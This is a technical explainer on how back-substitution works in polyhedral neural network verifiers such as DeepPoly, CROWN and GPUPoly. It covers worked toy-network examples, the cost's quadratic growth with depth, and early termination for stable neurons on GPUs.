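# The computational cost of back-substitution and polyhedral neural network analysis on GPUs

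## What does back-substitution compute in the analysis of a neural network?

Neural network verification, a branch of formal methods, tries to prove that a statement about a trained network holds for every input in some region. Back-substitution is the central calculation in a family of verifiers that bound each neuron by linear inequalities. It starts from an inequality that relates a neuron to the layer just before it, then rewrites that inequality in terms of successively earlier layers until only the network's inputs remain. The resulting bounds can be much tighter than those of faster methods, but the rewriting takes most of the running time, and that time grows steeply with the depth of the network. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, the best-known verifier of this family.

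### What a verifier tries to prove

Most of what follows involves only two kinds of layer, affine and ReLU. An affine layer computes each neuron as a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, plus a constant called the bias. Fully connected and convolutional layers are both affine. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer applies max(0, x) to each neuron separately, so negative values become zero and positive values stay the same. A typical classifier alternates the two and ends with an affine layer that has one neuron per class. The class whose neuron has the largest value is the prediction.

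The usual property to prove is robustness. For an image that the network classifies correctly, the L-infinity region of radius ε is the box of images formed by changing each pixel value independently by at most ε. The network is robust on this box if it gives every image in it the same class as the original. There are too many images to test individually. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre et al., 2021) gives the example of an image with 3,072 pixel values and a radius of one intensity step, 1/255. The box then holds 3^3072 images.

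A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false statement. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always returns a yes or no answer. Complete verification can require a lot of computation. For ReLU networks, finding the smallest perturbation that changes the class is an NP-complete problem, as Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) recall in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could need several hours for a network of 300 neurons.

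DeepPoly is sound but incomplete. It computes a set that contains every output the network can produce on the input region, then checks whether the whole set satisfies the property. If it does, the property holds. If it does not, the result is inconclusive. There may be a real counterexample, or the approximation may be too coarse, as *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) notes.

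### Four bounds for every neuron

Interval analysis is the sound method that needs the least computation. It passes through the network once, from front to back, and records a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. To bound a weighted sum from above, it uses the upper bound of each neuron with a positive weight and the lower bound of each neuron with a negative weight. This ignores any relation between the neurons, so it counts two neurons with positive weights at their maximums even if they can never be large at the same time.

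DeepPoly attaches four bounds to each neuron. Two are polyhedral bounds, linear inequalities that bound the neuron from below and above by weighted sums of earlier neurons plus constants. The other two are concrete bounds, the numerical lower and upper limits l and u on the neuron's value over the whole input region.

For an affine neuron both polyhedral bounds are just its definition, so nothing is lost. A ReLU neuron y = max(0, x) depends on the concrete bounds of its input x. If l ≥ 0, then y = x everywhere on the region, and if u ≤ 0, then y = 0. In both cases the ReLU is exactly linear and its input is a stable neuron. If l < 0 < u, the input is an unstable neuron, and no single linear function describes the ReLU. DeepPoly then encloses it between two lines:

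λ·x ≤ y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the end points of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line is valid for any slope λ between 0 and 1. DeepPoly restricts λ to 0 or 1 and uses the value that leaves the smaller area between the lines, so λ = 0 when u ≤ −l and λ = 1 otherwise.

The lower lines y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are both true, but Singh, Gehr and colleagues allow only one lower line and one upper line per ReLU to limit the number of bounds. If a neuron's sum contains p unstable ReLUs with positive weights, substituting both lower lines for each of them would produce 2^p lower bounds on that neuron.

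The concrete bounds on a ReLU's input determine whether the neuron is stable and, if it is not, the size of the gap between the two lines that bound its output. The purpose of back-substitution is to make these bounds tight.

### A small network by hand

Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, work through a toy network taken from the original DeepPoly paper. Its inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and its first layers compute:

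- x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2
- x5 = ReLU(x3) and x6 = ReLU(x4)
- x7 = x5 + x6 and x8 = x5 − x6

Both x3 and x4 range over [−2, 2], so both are unstable. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper lines are x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 and x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1, and x5 and x6 each have a concrete lower bound of 0 and upper bound of 2.

Interval analysis now gives x7 ≤ 2 + 2 = 4. But x7 can't equal 4, because x5 equals 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then x4 and x6 are 0.

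Back-substitution replaces x5 and x6 by their upper lines, which gives x7 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2. Inserting the concrete bounds of x3 and x4 at this point yields 4 again, so the first replacement has bought nothing. The next one replaces x3 and x4 by their definitions:

x7 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2

The two x2 terms cancel, and since x1 is at most 1, x7 is at most 3. The gain comes entirely from this cancellation, which is possible only once both terms are expressed in the same variables.

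The true maximum of x7 is 2. The remaining gap between the computed bound and this maximum comes from the lines drawn around the two ReLUs. The analysis is incomplete because of this gap, so it cannot prove that x7 never exceeds 2.5, even though this is true.

The formula for x8 contains x6 with coefficient −1, so an upper bound on x8 needs a lower bound on x6. The two candidate lower lines for x6 leave equal areas here, so Zhong and colleagues break the tie by choosing λ = 1, which gives x6 ≥ x4. The successive upper bounds on x8 are then as follows.

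| Written in terms of | Upper bound on x7 | Largest value | Upper bound on x8 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5, x6 | x5 + x6 | 4 | x5 − x6 | 2 |
| x3, x4 | 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2 | 4 | 0.5·x3 − x4 + 1 | 4 |
| x1, x2 | x1 + 2 | 3 | −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |

The best bound on x8, which is 2, appears at the first step, and further substitution gives looser bounds. The bound of 2 is exact because x8 equals 2 at x1 = x2 = 1. The first row uses the concrete bound x6 ≥ 0. The second row replaces x6 with x4, which can fall to −2, so the calculation no longer uses the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative.

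So substituting further back does not always improve the bounds. Both Zhong and colleagues and Müller and colleagues describe an analysis that evaluates a candidate at every layer and keeps the smallest upper bound and the largest lower bound. The best candidate is valid because they all are. In the example, this leaves x7 in [0, 3] and x8 in [−2, 2]. The original paper breaks the tie the other way, with x6 ≥ 0, and obtains an upper bound of 2 for x8 at every step. Its rules take the value at the end of the substitution.

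A robustness proof applies the same procedure at the output. For each rival class, the analysis adds an affine neuron equal to the correct class's score minus the rival's, and tries to find a positive lower bound on it. Comparing the two scores' concrete bounds would be much weaker. For example, if x7 and x8 were the scores of two classes, their ranges, [0, 3] and [−2, 2], would overlap, so the bounds alone wouldn't show which score is higher. But x7 − x8 = (x5 + x6) − (x5 − x6) = 2·x6, and x6 is never negative, so x8 can equal x7 but not exceed it.

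### One step as a matrix product

In a real network a layer may have many thousands of neurons, and an implementation rewrites their bounds together. Müller and colleagues collect the bounds in a coefficient matrix M^k. It has one row for each neuron of the layer under analysis and one column for each neuron of an earlier layer k. A second matrix, F^k, holds the bounds of layer k's own neurons in terms of layer k−1. One step of back-substitution is then

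M^(k−1) = M^k · F^k

with the constant terms in a separate vector. Each entry of the product sums the contributions of all neurons in layer k to one coefficient, and it is in these sums that terms cancel.

For an affine layer, F^k is the weight matrix itself, because the upper and lower polyhedral bounds coincide. A ReLU layer takes more care, since each coefficient's sign decides which of the two lines to insert, and the same neuron can have a positive coefficient in one row and a negative one in another. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, handle this by splitting the coefficients into a positive and a negative part. In matrix form, for upper bounds, the step reads

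M^(k−1) = M₊^k · U + M₋^k · L

where M₊^k keeps the positive entries of M^k and M₋^k the negative ones, and U and L are diagonal matrices with the slopes of the upper and lower lines. For lower bounds U and L change places. The row for x8 in the example starts as (1, −1). The ReLU step turns it into (0.5, −1) and adds a constant of 1, and multiplication by the first layer's weights, whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), gives (−0.5, 1.5), as in the table.

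The sign rule also keeps the procedure sound. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with an expression at least as large, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with one at least as small. No replacement can lower the bound, so the final expression, in terms of the inputs, is still an upper bound on the neuron being analyzed over the whole input region.

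Back-substitution resembles backpropagation, the method that computes gradients during training. Both run from back to front and multiply by the network's weights along the way. Backpropagation carries the derivatives of a single number, the training loss, which are used to adjust the weights, while back-substitution leaves the weights unchanged and carries inequalities that hold over an entire region of inputs. The difference that most affects their workload is where they start. Backpropagation usually starts from the last layer, which tends to be small. DeepPoly has to start again from every layer that feeds a ReLU, because the lines that bound the ReLU depend on its input's concrete bounds. Müller and colleagues point out that these intermediate layers typically contain orders of magnitude more neurons than the last one, so back-substitution needs more computation and memory than backpropagation.

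### CROWN and the move to GPUs

CROWN is closely related to DeepPoly. Zhang, Weng and colleagues published it shortly before DeepPoly to compute a perturbation size below which no attack can succeed. Like DeepPoly, CROWN encloses each activation function between two lines, carries the linear bounds back to the input and chooses the line by the sign of the coefficient. From the start it also covered other activation functions, including the sigmoid and the arctangent. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, observe that DeepPoly and CROWN use the same relaxation and give numerically identical bounds, though their implementations differ. The bounds match when both methods use the same lower slopes, a choice CROWN leaves open.

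Results about one method therefore often carry over to the other. The enclosing lines define a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that a general solver could handle directly. In *Fastened CROWN* (2019), Lyu, Ko and colleagues prove that CROWN's backward pass already returns the optimum of this program, provided that it uses the same lines for a given neuron throughout. Müller and colleagues call back-substitution a greedy approximation, but their linear program also includes the concrete bounds as constraints, which substitution can lose, as the x8 example shows.

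The shortcut matters because linear-program solvers are hard to run in parallel. According to *Beta-CROWN* (2021), CROWN on a GPU or similar accelerator can be a few orders of magnitude faster than a verifier that uses such a solver. CROWN-based tools are still competitive. α-β-CROWN came first in the extended track of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), with 600 points to the runner-up's 574.

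A GPU, or graphics processing unit, performs thousands of identical arithmetic operations at the same time. This suits back-substitution, because each row of the coefficient matrix can be computed independently of the others. But GPU memory is limited. The machine Müller and colleagues used for their experiments had 512 GB of main memory and a graphics card with 16 GB. A dense coefficient matrix between two layers of 100,000 neurons each has ten billion entries, which take up 40 GB at four bytes each.

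## Why does the cost of full back-substitution grow with the square of depth?

One step of back-substitution is a matrix product, so the total computation depends on the size of the matrices and the number of products. Suppose a network has n affine layers with at most N neurons each, and at most N inputs. The matrices M^k and F^k then have at most N rows and N columns. Their product has N² entries, each a sum of N terms, so one step takes N³ multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). A step through a ReLU layer only multiplies each coefficient by a slope, which takes N² multiplications. For N = 1,000, that is a thousandth of the work of an affine step, so we can leave it out of the count.

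The bounds of affine layer ℓ start out as its own weights, which already express its neurons in terms of the layer before. Getting from there to the input takes ℓ − 1 products. Full back-substitution does this for every layer, so the number of products is

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

and the total cost is about n²·N³/2. In the usual notation, which drops constant factors, this is O(n²·N³). Zhang and colleagues stated the bound for CROWN in 2018, and Müller and colleagues derive the same one for DeepPoly.

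With N = 1,000, each matrix product takes a billion multiply-adds. A 10-layer network needs 45 products and a 20-layer network needs 190, so doubling the depth slightly more than quadruples the work. The actual counts are twice as high because the lower and upper bounds use different lines at each ReLU and therefore need separate passes.

### Why one pass from the output is not enough

A back-substitution pass from the output uses two lines to bound each unstable ReLU it crosses, one from below and one from above. These lines depend on the concrete bounds l and u of the ReLU's input. Computing tight values for l and u requires another back-substitution pass, starting from the layer that holds this input. That pass crosses all the earlier ReLUs, so their lines must be computed first.

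The analysis has to move forward through the network one layer at a time, and at each layer it runs all the way back to the input. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, call this an "outer forward pass, inner backward pass". The cost grows with the square of depth because these two loops over the layers are nested.

Any valid l and u would keep the analysis sound, including those from interval analysis, but looser bounds make the ReLU approximation less precise. At x = 0, where the ReLU's output is 0, the upper line has height −u·l/(u − l). This height is 1 with bounds of −2 and 2, and 2 with bounds of −4 and 4. The error then enters the bounds of every later layer that depends on the neuron. Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable, which introduces avoidable error.

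Current tools let the user choose whether to run backward passes from hidden layers. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a verifier that first runs an interval pass, then backward passes from the hidden layers that still contain unstable neurons, and finally one from the output. It also supports CROWN-IBP, a variant that skips the hidden-layer passes and keeps the interval bounds there, which takes less computation but gives less precise results.

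### What the hidden layers add to the bill

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi et al., 2020) compares the methods in units of r, the computation needed to run the network once on one input. Interval analysis computes two numbers per neuron instead of one, so its computation is also proportional to r. Back-substituting one output neuron takes about as much computation as one backpropagation pass, which is proportional to r too, so a network with ten outputs needs about 10·r.

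The cost of full back-substitution is r times the number of neurons that need bounds, including hidden ones. In a fully connected network, r is about n·N² and there are about n·N neurons, so the cost is about n²·N³, which agrees with the earlier formula.

The table gives the number of multiply-adds for a network with 1,000 inputs, nine hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and ten outputs. Every row except inference is the total for the lower and upper bounds.

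| Method | Cost grows with | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | r | 9 million |
| Interval analysis | r | 18 million |
| Interval analysis, then back-substitution from the outputs only | outputs × r | 200 million |
| Forward linear bounds | inputs × r | 16 billion |
| Full back-substitution | all neurons × r | 72 billion |

The final pass from the ten outputs accounts for 0.18 billion of the 72 billion operations in the last row, or 0.25%. The rest compute bounds for hidden neurons, which are used only to place the lines around the ReLUs. Skipping those passes reduces the number of operations by a factor of about 360 in this example. Xu and colleagues conclude that full back-substitution cannot scale to large networks or be used for efficient training, and in their training experiments they combine interval bounds with a backward pass from the output.

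Interval analysis is sometimes the more precise method, though. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compares a "quadratic algorithm", which bounds each layer in terms of all the earlier ones, with a "simple algorithm", which uses only the numerical bounds of the layer just before. The simple algorithm tends to do better on networks with few or very narrow layers, and the quadratic one does better on other networks. The paper's method runs both and gets a better bound in each layer. The simple algorithm takes only about n·N² operations, so running it alongside the quadratic one adds little computation.

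### Forward propagation of linear bounds

When the analysis reaches layer ℓ, it has already bounded every neuron of layer ℓ − 1 by linear functions of the inputs. To save work, it could substitute those functions directly and stop after one step, instead of back-substituting through all the earlier layers again. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) derives this method by shortening CROWN's backward passes to a single layer. Xu and colleagues call it the forward mode.

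Each layer now needs one product instead of ℓ − 1, so the amount of computation grows linearly with depth. It also grows with the number of inputs, because every neuron has one coefficient per input. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 inputs. The method only has to count inputs that can vary within the region, so it needs little computation when a property perturbs just a few. Xu and colleagues suggest it for networks with few inputs and many outputs, such as image generators.

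This loses some of the cancellation that makes back-substitution precise. Xu and colleagues show the loss on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) use the same network in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* and add the exact range, which they computed with an integer-programming solver.

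| Method | Lower bound on the output | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis | −56 | 32 |
| Forward linear bounds | −56 | 24.3 |
| Back-substitution | −42 | 24.3 |
| Exact range | −33 | 18.9 |

Forward propagation matches back-substitution on the upper bound, but on the lower bound it does no better than intervals. The reason lies in how the two methods treat a neuron that reaches the output by two routes. Call the outputs of the first hidden layer a and b. The second layer computes p = 4a − 2b and q = 2a + b, and the network returns −2·ReLU(p) + ReLU(q). Since a and b are never negative, neither is q, and ReLU(q) is just q. The neuron p is unstable, with bounds of −36 and 28, so its upper line is 0.4375·p + 15.75. Inserting this line gives

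output ≥ −0.875·p + q − 31.5 = −1.5·a + 2.75·b − 31.5

The coefficient of a is −1.5, the sum of −3.5 through p and +2 through q. Back-substitution adds these two terms before it replaces a with a line. Because the sum is negative, it uses the upper line for a, and the final bound is −42.

Forward propagation has already replaced a before this point. Its upper bound on p contains the upper line for a, and its lower bound on q contains the lower line, which is 0 in this example. The −3.5 and the +2 therefore never offset each other. The resulting bound of −56 uses a large value for a in one place and zero in another, although it is the same neuron. Both methods use the same lines around the ReLUs here, so the whole difference comes from the order of substitution. In a deep network, many routes lead from an early neuron to a late one, so forward propagation can lose more of these cancellations.

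There are many compromises between taking one step of back-substitution and taking all of them. *BaB-ND* (2024), a method for planning robot motion with learned models, stops its backward passes early, which reduces the computation from quadratic to linear in the number of layers, or even lower.

### Where "quadratic" is only rough

The formula takes N to be the width of the widest layer, which can badly overstate the work. The number of multiply-adds needed to pass bounds on layer ℓ through layer k is the product of three widths, those of layers ℓ, k and k − 1. If only the fifth layer in the network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons is widened to 10,000, N becomes 10,000 and the formula gives 45 trillion multiply-adds for one set of bounds. Adding up the actual products gives 162 billion, nearly 280 times fewer.

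Measured times also show the effect. Zhang and colleagues timed CROWN on a single CPU thread with networks for CIFAR-10. It took 16.7 seconds on average with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, and 49.3 seconds with six layers of 2,048. According to n²·N³, the second network should take almost six times as long as the first, but it took about three times as long. Most of the discrepancy comes from the input, which has 3,072 values for both networks. The last product of every pass ends at the input, so doubling the width of the layers makes that product take four times as much computation instead of eight. Using the real widths, the second network should take about 3.8 times as long. The rest of the discrepancy can't be explained from the timings alone, because each one covers a whole search for the largest radius that CROWN can prove, and the number of search steps may differ.

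Two further properties of real networks reduce the work. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, so most entries of F^k are zero and a dense product spends most of its operations on zeros. A neuron already known to be stable needs no further substitution, so the analysis can drop its row from the coefficient matrix. The nested loops remain, but the products inside them can shrink so much that depth alone is a poor predictor of running time.

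The formula also counts operations rather than running time. As long as a GPU has spare capacity, a wider layer takes hardly any longer than a narrow one, because the extra rows run in parallel. Extra depth is harder to parallelize because each step of a pass starts from the result of the previous step, and the pass for layer ℓ cannot cross its first ReLU until the pass for layer ℓ − 1 has finished. Even on unlimited hardware, the number of consecutive products would therefore grow with the square of depth, from 45 for a 10-layer network to 190 for a 20-layer network.

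### Hours for a single image

This much computation made large networks impractical to analyze on ordinary processors. In their 2021 work on modular analysis, Zhong and colleagues ran the CPU version of DeepPoly on ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers and 558,000 neurons, using a 24-core processor and 64 GB of memory. Residual networks have shortcut connections that skip a few layers and add a layer's output back in later. With a radius of ε = 0.002, about half an intensity step per pixel, DeepPoly took around 29 hours to analyze one image. At ε = 8/255, the radius that Müller and colleagues use for the same kind of network, it took around 41 hours.

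These are single runs, so they show the scale of the problem but don't give a precise average. That scale is plausible given the comparison with inference, since bounding every neuron separately takes up to 558,000 backward passes through parts of the network, where training would need one.

The formula contains no ε, so it does not explain why the larger region took 12 hours longer. A likely cause is how the CPU version stores its bounds. According to Müller and colleagues, it keeps a list of neurons and their coefficients instead of a full matrix. A neuron that is zero over the whole region drops out of the list, and a larger region has fewer such neurons.

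Zhong and colleagues planned to test 100 images with a three-hour limit for each. DeepPoly did not finish any image on their residual networks within the limit. Without the limit, 100 images at 29 hours each would have taken the machine four months.

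## When can back-substitution stop early without loosening the result?

Back-substitution for a hidden neuron can stop as soon as zero no longer lies strictly between the neuron's concrete bounds, so a lower bound of exactly 0 is enough. These bounds serve mainly to place the lines around the neuron's ReLU, and a neuron that meets this condition needs no such lines. If its lower bound is 0.1, its ReLU is y = x, and raising the bound to 0.3 by further substitution does not change that. Müller and colleagues use this termination criterion in GPUPoly, their GPU version of DeepPoly. The original DeepPoly algorithm has no such test and carries every ReLU input back to the input layer.

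### The procedure in GPUPoly

GPUPoly starts with an interval pass through the whole network, which gives every neuron provisional concrete bounds. It then moves forward through the network. At each ReLU layer it takes four steps:

1. It compares the provisional bounds of the layer's inputs with zero and copies the rows of the unstable neurons into a smaller coefficient matrix.
2. It back-substitutes the smaller matrix. At regular points on the way it recomputes the concrete bounds and removes the row of any neuron that has become stable.
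3. It assigns the resulting bounds to the neurons they belong to.
4. It runs interval analysis again over the layers that follow, starting from the improved bounds.

The last step can make back-substitution unnecessary for later neurons. Suppose the toy network also had the neurons z = x7 − 1 and w = ReLU(z) − 2.5. The first interval pass puts x7 in [0, 4], z in [−1, 3] and w in [−2.5, 0.5], so z and w both look unstable. Back-substitution lowers the upper bound of z to 2. The next interval pass puts w in [−2.5, −0.5], so w is stable and GPUPoly does not need to back-substitute it.

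The work in each matrix product is proportional to the number of rows. The network with nine hidden layers of 1,000 neurons needed 72 billion multiply-adds for full back-substitution. If the first interval pass left only a tenth of the neurons in each layer unstable, the total would fall to about 7.5 billion, including all the interval passes. The total would still grow quadratically with depth, because the remaining rows go back through as many layers as before. The number of consecutive products falls only when every row of a pass is dropped before the pass reaches the input.

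In the worst case, every neuron is unstable and GPUPoly computes every back-substitution in full. Müller and colleagues describe the extra steps as negligible, and a count of operations for the same network supports this. The interval passes take about 90 million multiply-adds. Recomputing the concrete bounds after every product takes one multiply-add per coefficient, compared with 1,000 for the product itself, and adds about 72 million. Together, these two steps make up roughly 0.2% of the total.

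With early termination, the running time depends on the image and the radius as well as the architecture. A larger radius widens the interval bounds and leaves more neurons unstable. Training also affects the running time. The slides *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* describe networks trained on adversarial images generated by projected gradient descent as the notable exception to GPUPoly's speedup.

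### Removing rows in parallel

A sequential program can easily delete rows by copying the ones to keep one after another and counting as it goes. On a GPU, one thread handles each row and all threads run at once. Each thread can check whether its own row stays, but the row's new position depends on how many earlier rows stay. GPUPoly computes these counts with a parallel prefix sum, which gives each position in a list the sum of the entries before it.

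Each thread writes 1 if its neuron is still unstable and 0 if it is stable. With six rows, the result could look like this:

| Row | Concrete bounds | Flag | Sum of earlier flags | New row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.5, 3] | 0 | 0 | removed |
| 1 | [−1, 2] | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | [−4, 1] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | [−3, −1] | 0 | 2 | removed |
| 4 | [0, 4] | 0 | 2 | removed |
| 5 | [−2, 2] | 1 | 2 | 2 |

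Each remaining row's position in the new matrix is the sum of the flags before it. These positions are distinct and have no gaps, so the threads can copy their rows simultaneously. Each thread also writes its row's old number into an index array, which here becomes (1, 2, 5). After back-substitution, GPUPoly uses this array to assign the bounds from new row 2 to neuron 5.

The sums can be computed in parallel. In a common method, every entry adds the entry one place before it, then the entry two places before, then four, doubling the distance each round. The flags 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 become 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 after one round, then 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, and finally 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3. These totals include each row's own flag, so subtracting that flag gives the sums in the table. Six rows take three rounds, and 100,000 rows take 17.

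The new matrix is dense and contiguous, so the next product runs on it like on any other matrix, only with fewer rows.

### Is the result really the same?

Müller and colleagues state that GPUPoly guarantees the same result as the original algorithm. They argue that this holds because GPUPoly finishes all earlier ReLU layers before it starts on a new one, so every back-substitution uses the best available lines for the ReLUs it crosses. Stopping early for a stable neuron leaves its concrete bounds loose but doesn't change its line, which is y = x or y = 0.

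The toy network can test this once it has another ReLU layer and an output:

- x9 = ReLU(x7) and x10 = ReLU(x8)
- x11 = x9 + x10 + 1

The interval pass gives x7 in [0, 4] and x8 in [−2, 2]. GPUPoly therefore skips x7, whose upper bound stays at 4 although back-substitution would have lowered it to 3. It does back-substitute x8, whose bounds remain −2 and 2. For the upper bound of x11, the analysis inserts x9 = x7 and x10 ≤ 0.5·x8 + 1 and continues to the input:

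x11 ≤ x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2 = 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2 ≤ 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4 = x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4

The largest value of the last expression is 5.5. The calculation does not use the upper bound of x7, so the result is the same whether that bound is 3 or 4.

But when the analysis keeps the best candidate from all layers, as Müller and colleagues describe, the intermediate candidates do use the concrete bounds of the neurons in those layers, including skipped neurons. This is harmless for x11, because its best candidate comes from the input layer, but not for x9 − x10, another output of the same network. The table lists the upper-bound candidates for both outputs, using slope λ = 1 for the lower lines where the two choices tie, as in the earlier calculation for x8.

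| Written in terms of | x11, full | x11, x7 skipped | x9 − x10, full | x9 − x10, x7 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x9, x10 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| x7, x8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| x5, x6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| x3, x4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| x1, x2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Smallest candidate | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 4 |

Full back-substitution proves that x9 − x10 is at most 3, while the version that skips x7 only proves that it is at most 4. The true maximum is 2. Full back-substitution gives the tighter bound because its best candidate combines x9 ≤ 3 with x10 ≥ 0. One more substitution loses x10 ≥ 0, as happened with x6 in the bound on x8, and every candidate after that is at least 4. Skipping x7 also loses x9 ≤ 3.

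The example also works without the tie. Adding a constant of 0.5 to x8 would make its bounds −1.5 and 2.5, and DeepPoly's area rule would then give λ = 1 without a tie-break. The two results would be 3 and 3.5.

Equality is therefore not guaranteed when intermediate candidates count, and the looser bound can make later bounds less precise. Suppose the network continued with ReLU(x9 − x10 − 3.5). Full back-substitution would give the input of this ReLU an upper bound of −0.5 and find the ReLU stable. The version that skips x7 would give an upper bound of 0.5 and would have to use a linear approximation for a ReLU that is in fact always zero. Both analyses remain sound, but the second may fail to prove a property that the first can prove.

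However, if the analysis uses concrete bounds only at the input layer, the loose upper bound of x7 never enters a later calculation. As long as both versions also treat the same neurons as stable, they use the same lines at every ReLU and arrive at the same bounds. The original paper by Singh and colleagues follows this input-layer rule, and *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) defines DeepPoly in the same way.

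The interval pass can also prove a ReLU stable when back-substitution to the input layer does not. With λ = 1 for both x5 and x6, substitution turns the lower bound of x7 into x3 + x4 = 2·x1, which can be −2. An analysis that used only this input-layer bound would classify x7 as unstable and approximate its ReLU. GPUPoly treats the ReLU exactly because the interval pass has already shown that x7, a sum of two non-negative numbers, is non-negative.

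In practice, these differences may rarely affect whether a proof succeeds. Müller and colleagues ran DeepPoly and GPUPoly on 500 test images for each of six networks, and they list one count of proved images per network, shared by both verifiers. This is good evidence that the verdicts agree on such networks, but it doesn't show whether the underlying bounds agree.

### BoxPoly and the CROWN-based tools

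In later work, Singh and colleagues, who built the verifier Scepter, call the selective analysis BoxPoly and list it separately from DeepPoly. BoxPoly keeps the interval bounds of stable neurons, refines the others by back-substitution and always bounds the output property in full. They name GPUPoly and auto_LiRPA, a Python library for bound computation, as existing implementations and time both tools in both modes.

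Their results show that skipping can let a tool analyse networks it otherwise could not. With a limit of 1,000 seconds and a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, GPUPoly completed BoxPoly but not DeepPoly on ResNet50, a residual network with 2.94 million neurons. auto_LiRPA completed BoxPoly on all seven networks with between 100,000 and a million neurons, and DeepPoly on six of them. The perturbation on ResNet50 was only about a hundredth of an intensity step per pixel, which favours skipping.

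Scepter analyzes images in batches, and if a neuron is unstable for one image, it refines that neuron for the whole batch. This can cancel much of the saving. If each neuron were unstable for 5% of images, independently of the others in the batch, a batch of 10 would refine about 40% of the neurons and a batch of 100 more than 99%. Similar images tend to share unstable neurons, so real figures should be lower. The problem doesn't arise for the networks above 100,000 neurons, because Singh and colleagues ran those one image at a time.

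α-β-CROWN inherits the same restriction from auto_LiRPA, which computes its bounds. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* describes Luna, a C++ counterpart to auto_LiRPA. Luna skips hidden layers without unstable neurons, as well as the first affine layer after the input, where interval bounds are already exact. In the remaining layers, it applies the backward pass only to unstable neurons. Unlike GPUPoly, Luna classifies neurons as stable or unstable from a single interval pass at the start and keeps those interval bounds fixed. In the example with w = ReLU(z) − 2.5, it would therefore still back-substitute w, although the improved bounds of z are already enough to prove w stable.

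The Luna paper justifies the restriction by describing the interval bounds of stable neurons as "already as tight as CROWN would produce". The neuron x7 is a counterexample, with an interval upper bound of 4 and a back-substituted one of 3. A line still represents a stable neuron's ReLU exactly, and a later pass needs nothing more than that line if it reads concrete bounds only at the input. Luna also skips the backward pass when only affine layers come before a neuron, on the grounds that interval bounds are exact there. They are exact after one affine layer but can be loose after two in a row. For example, x3 + x4 equals 2·x1 and lies in [−2, 2], but interval analysis gives [−4, 4].

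Leaving out stable neurons also helps with α-CROWN, a variant that adjusts the slope λ of each lower line by gradient descent instead of fixing it in advance, because every round of adjustment needs another backward pass. Only unstable neurons have a slope to adjust, so Luna creates these parameters only for them. According to *auto_LiRPA's Bound Options*, the library by default optimizes only the last layer's bounds, so the many passes from hidden layers aren't repeated in each round.

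## What is lost by stopping before the input layer or jumping over layers?

Partial back-substitution either stops before the input layer or uses a stored summary to jump over several layers at once. This saves work on unstable neurons but usually gives looser bounds. Early termination avoids this loss of precision because it only drops neurons that are already stable.

### Why a pass can stop anywhere

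No replacement can lower an upper bound or raise a lower one, so the expression remains a valid bound after every step. Back-substitution can therefore stop at any layer and insert that layer's concrete bounds.

Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) check this argument automatically in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*. Their tool, ProveSound, uses a solver to confirm that the expression is at least as large as the neuron before the first replacement, and that every replacement preserves this relation. The stopping point therefore does not affect soundness. One of the verifiers they checked, BALANCE Cert, is a variant of DeepPoly that always stops two layers back. Checking its rule for affine layers took about two seconds, and the result covers networks of any depth whose layers stay below a set width.

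Stopping early misses cancellations that would have occurred in earlier layers. In the toy network, x11 = ReLU(x7) + ReLU(x8) + 1, and the candidate upper bound for x11 is 6 at every layer except the input, where it is 5.5. In terms of x3 and x4, the bound is 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4, which reaches its maximum of 6 when x3 and x4 are both 2. That is impossible, because x3 = 2 requires x2 = 1 while x4 = 2 requires x2 = −1. Substituting back to the input combines the coefficients of x2, 0.75 from x3 and −0.25 from x4, into 0.5, which lowers the bound to 5.5.

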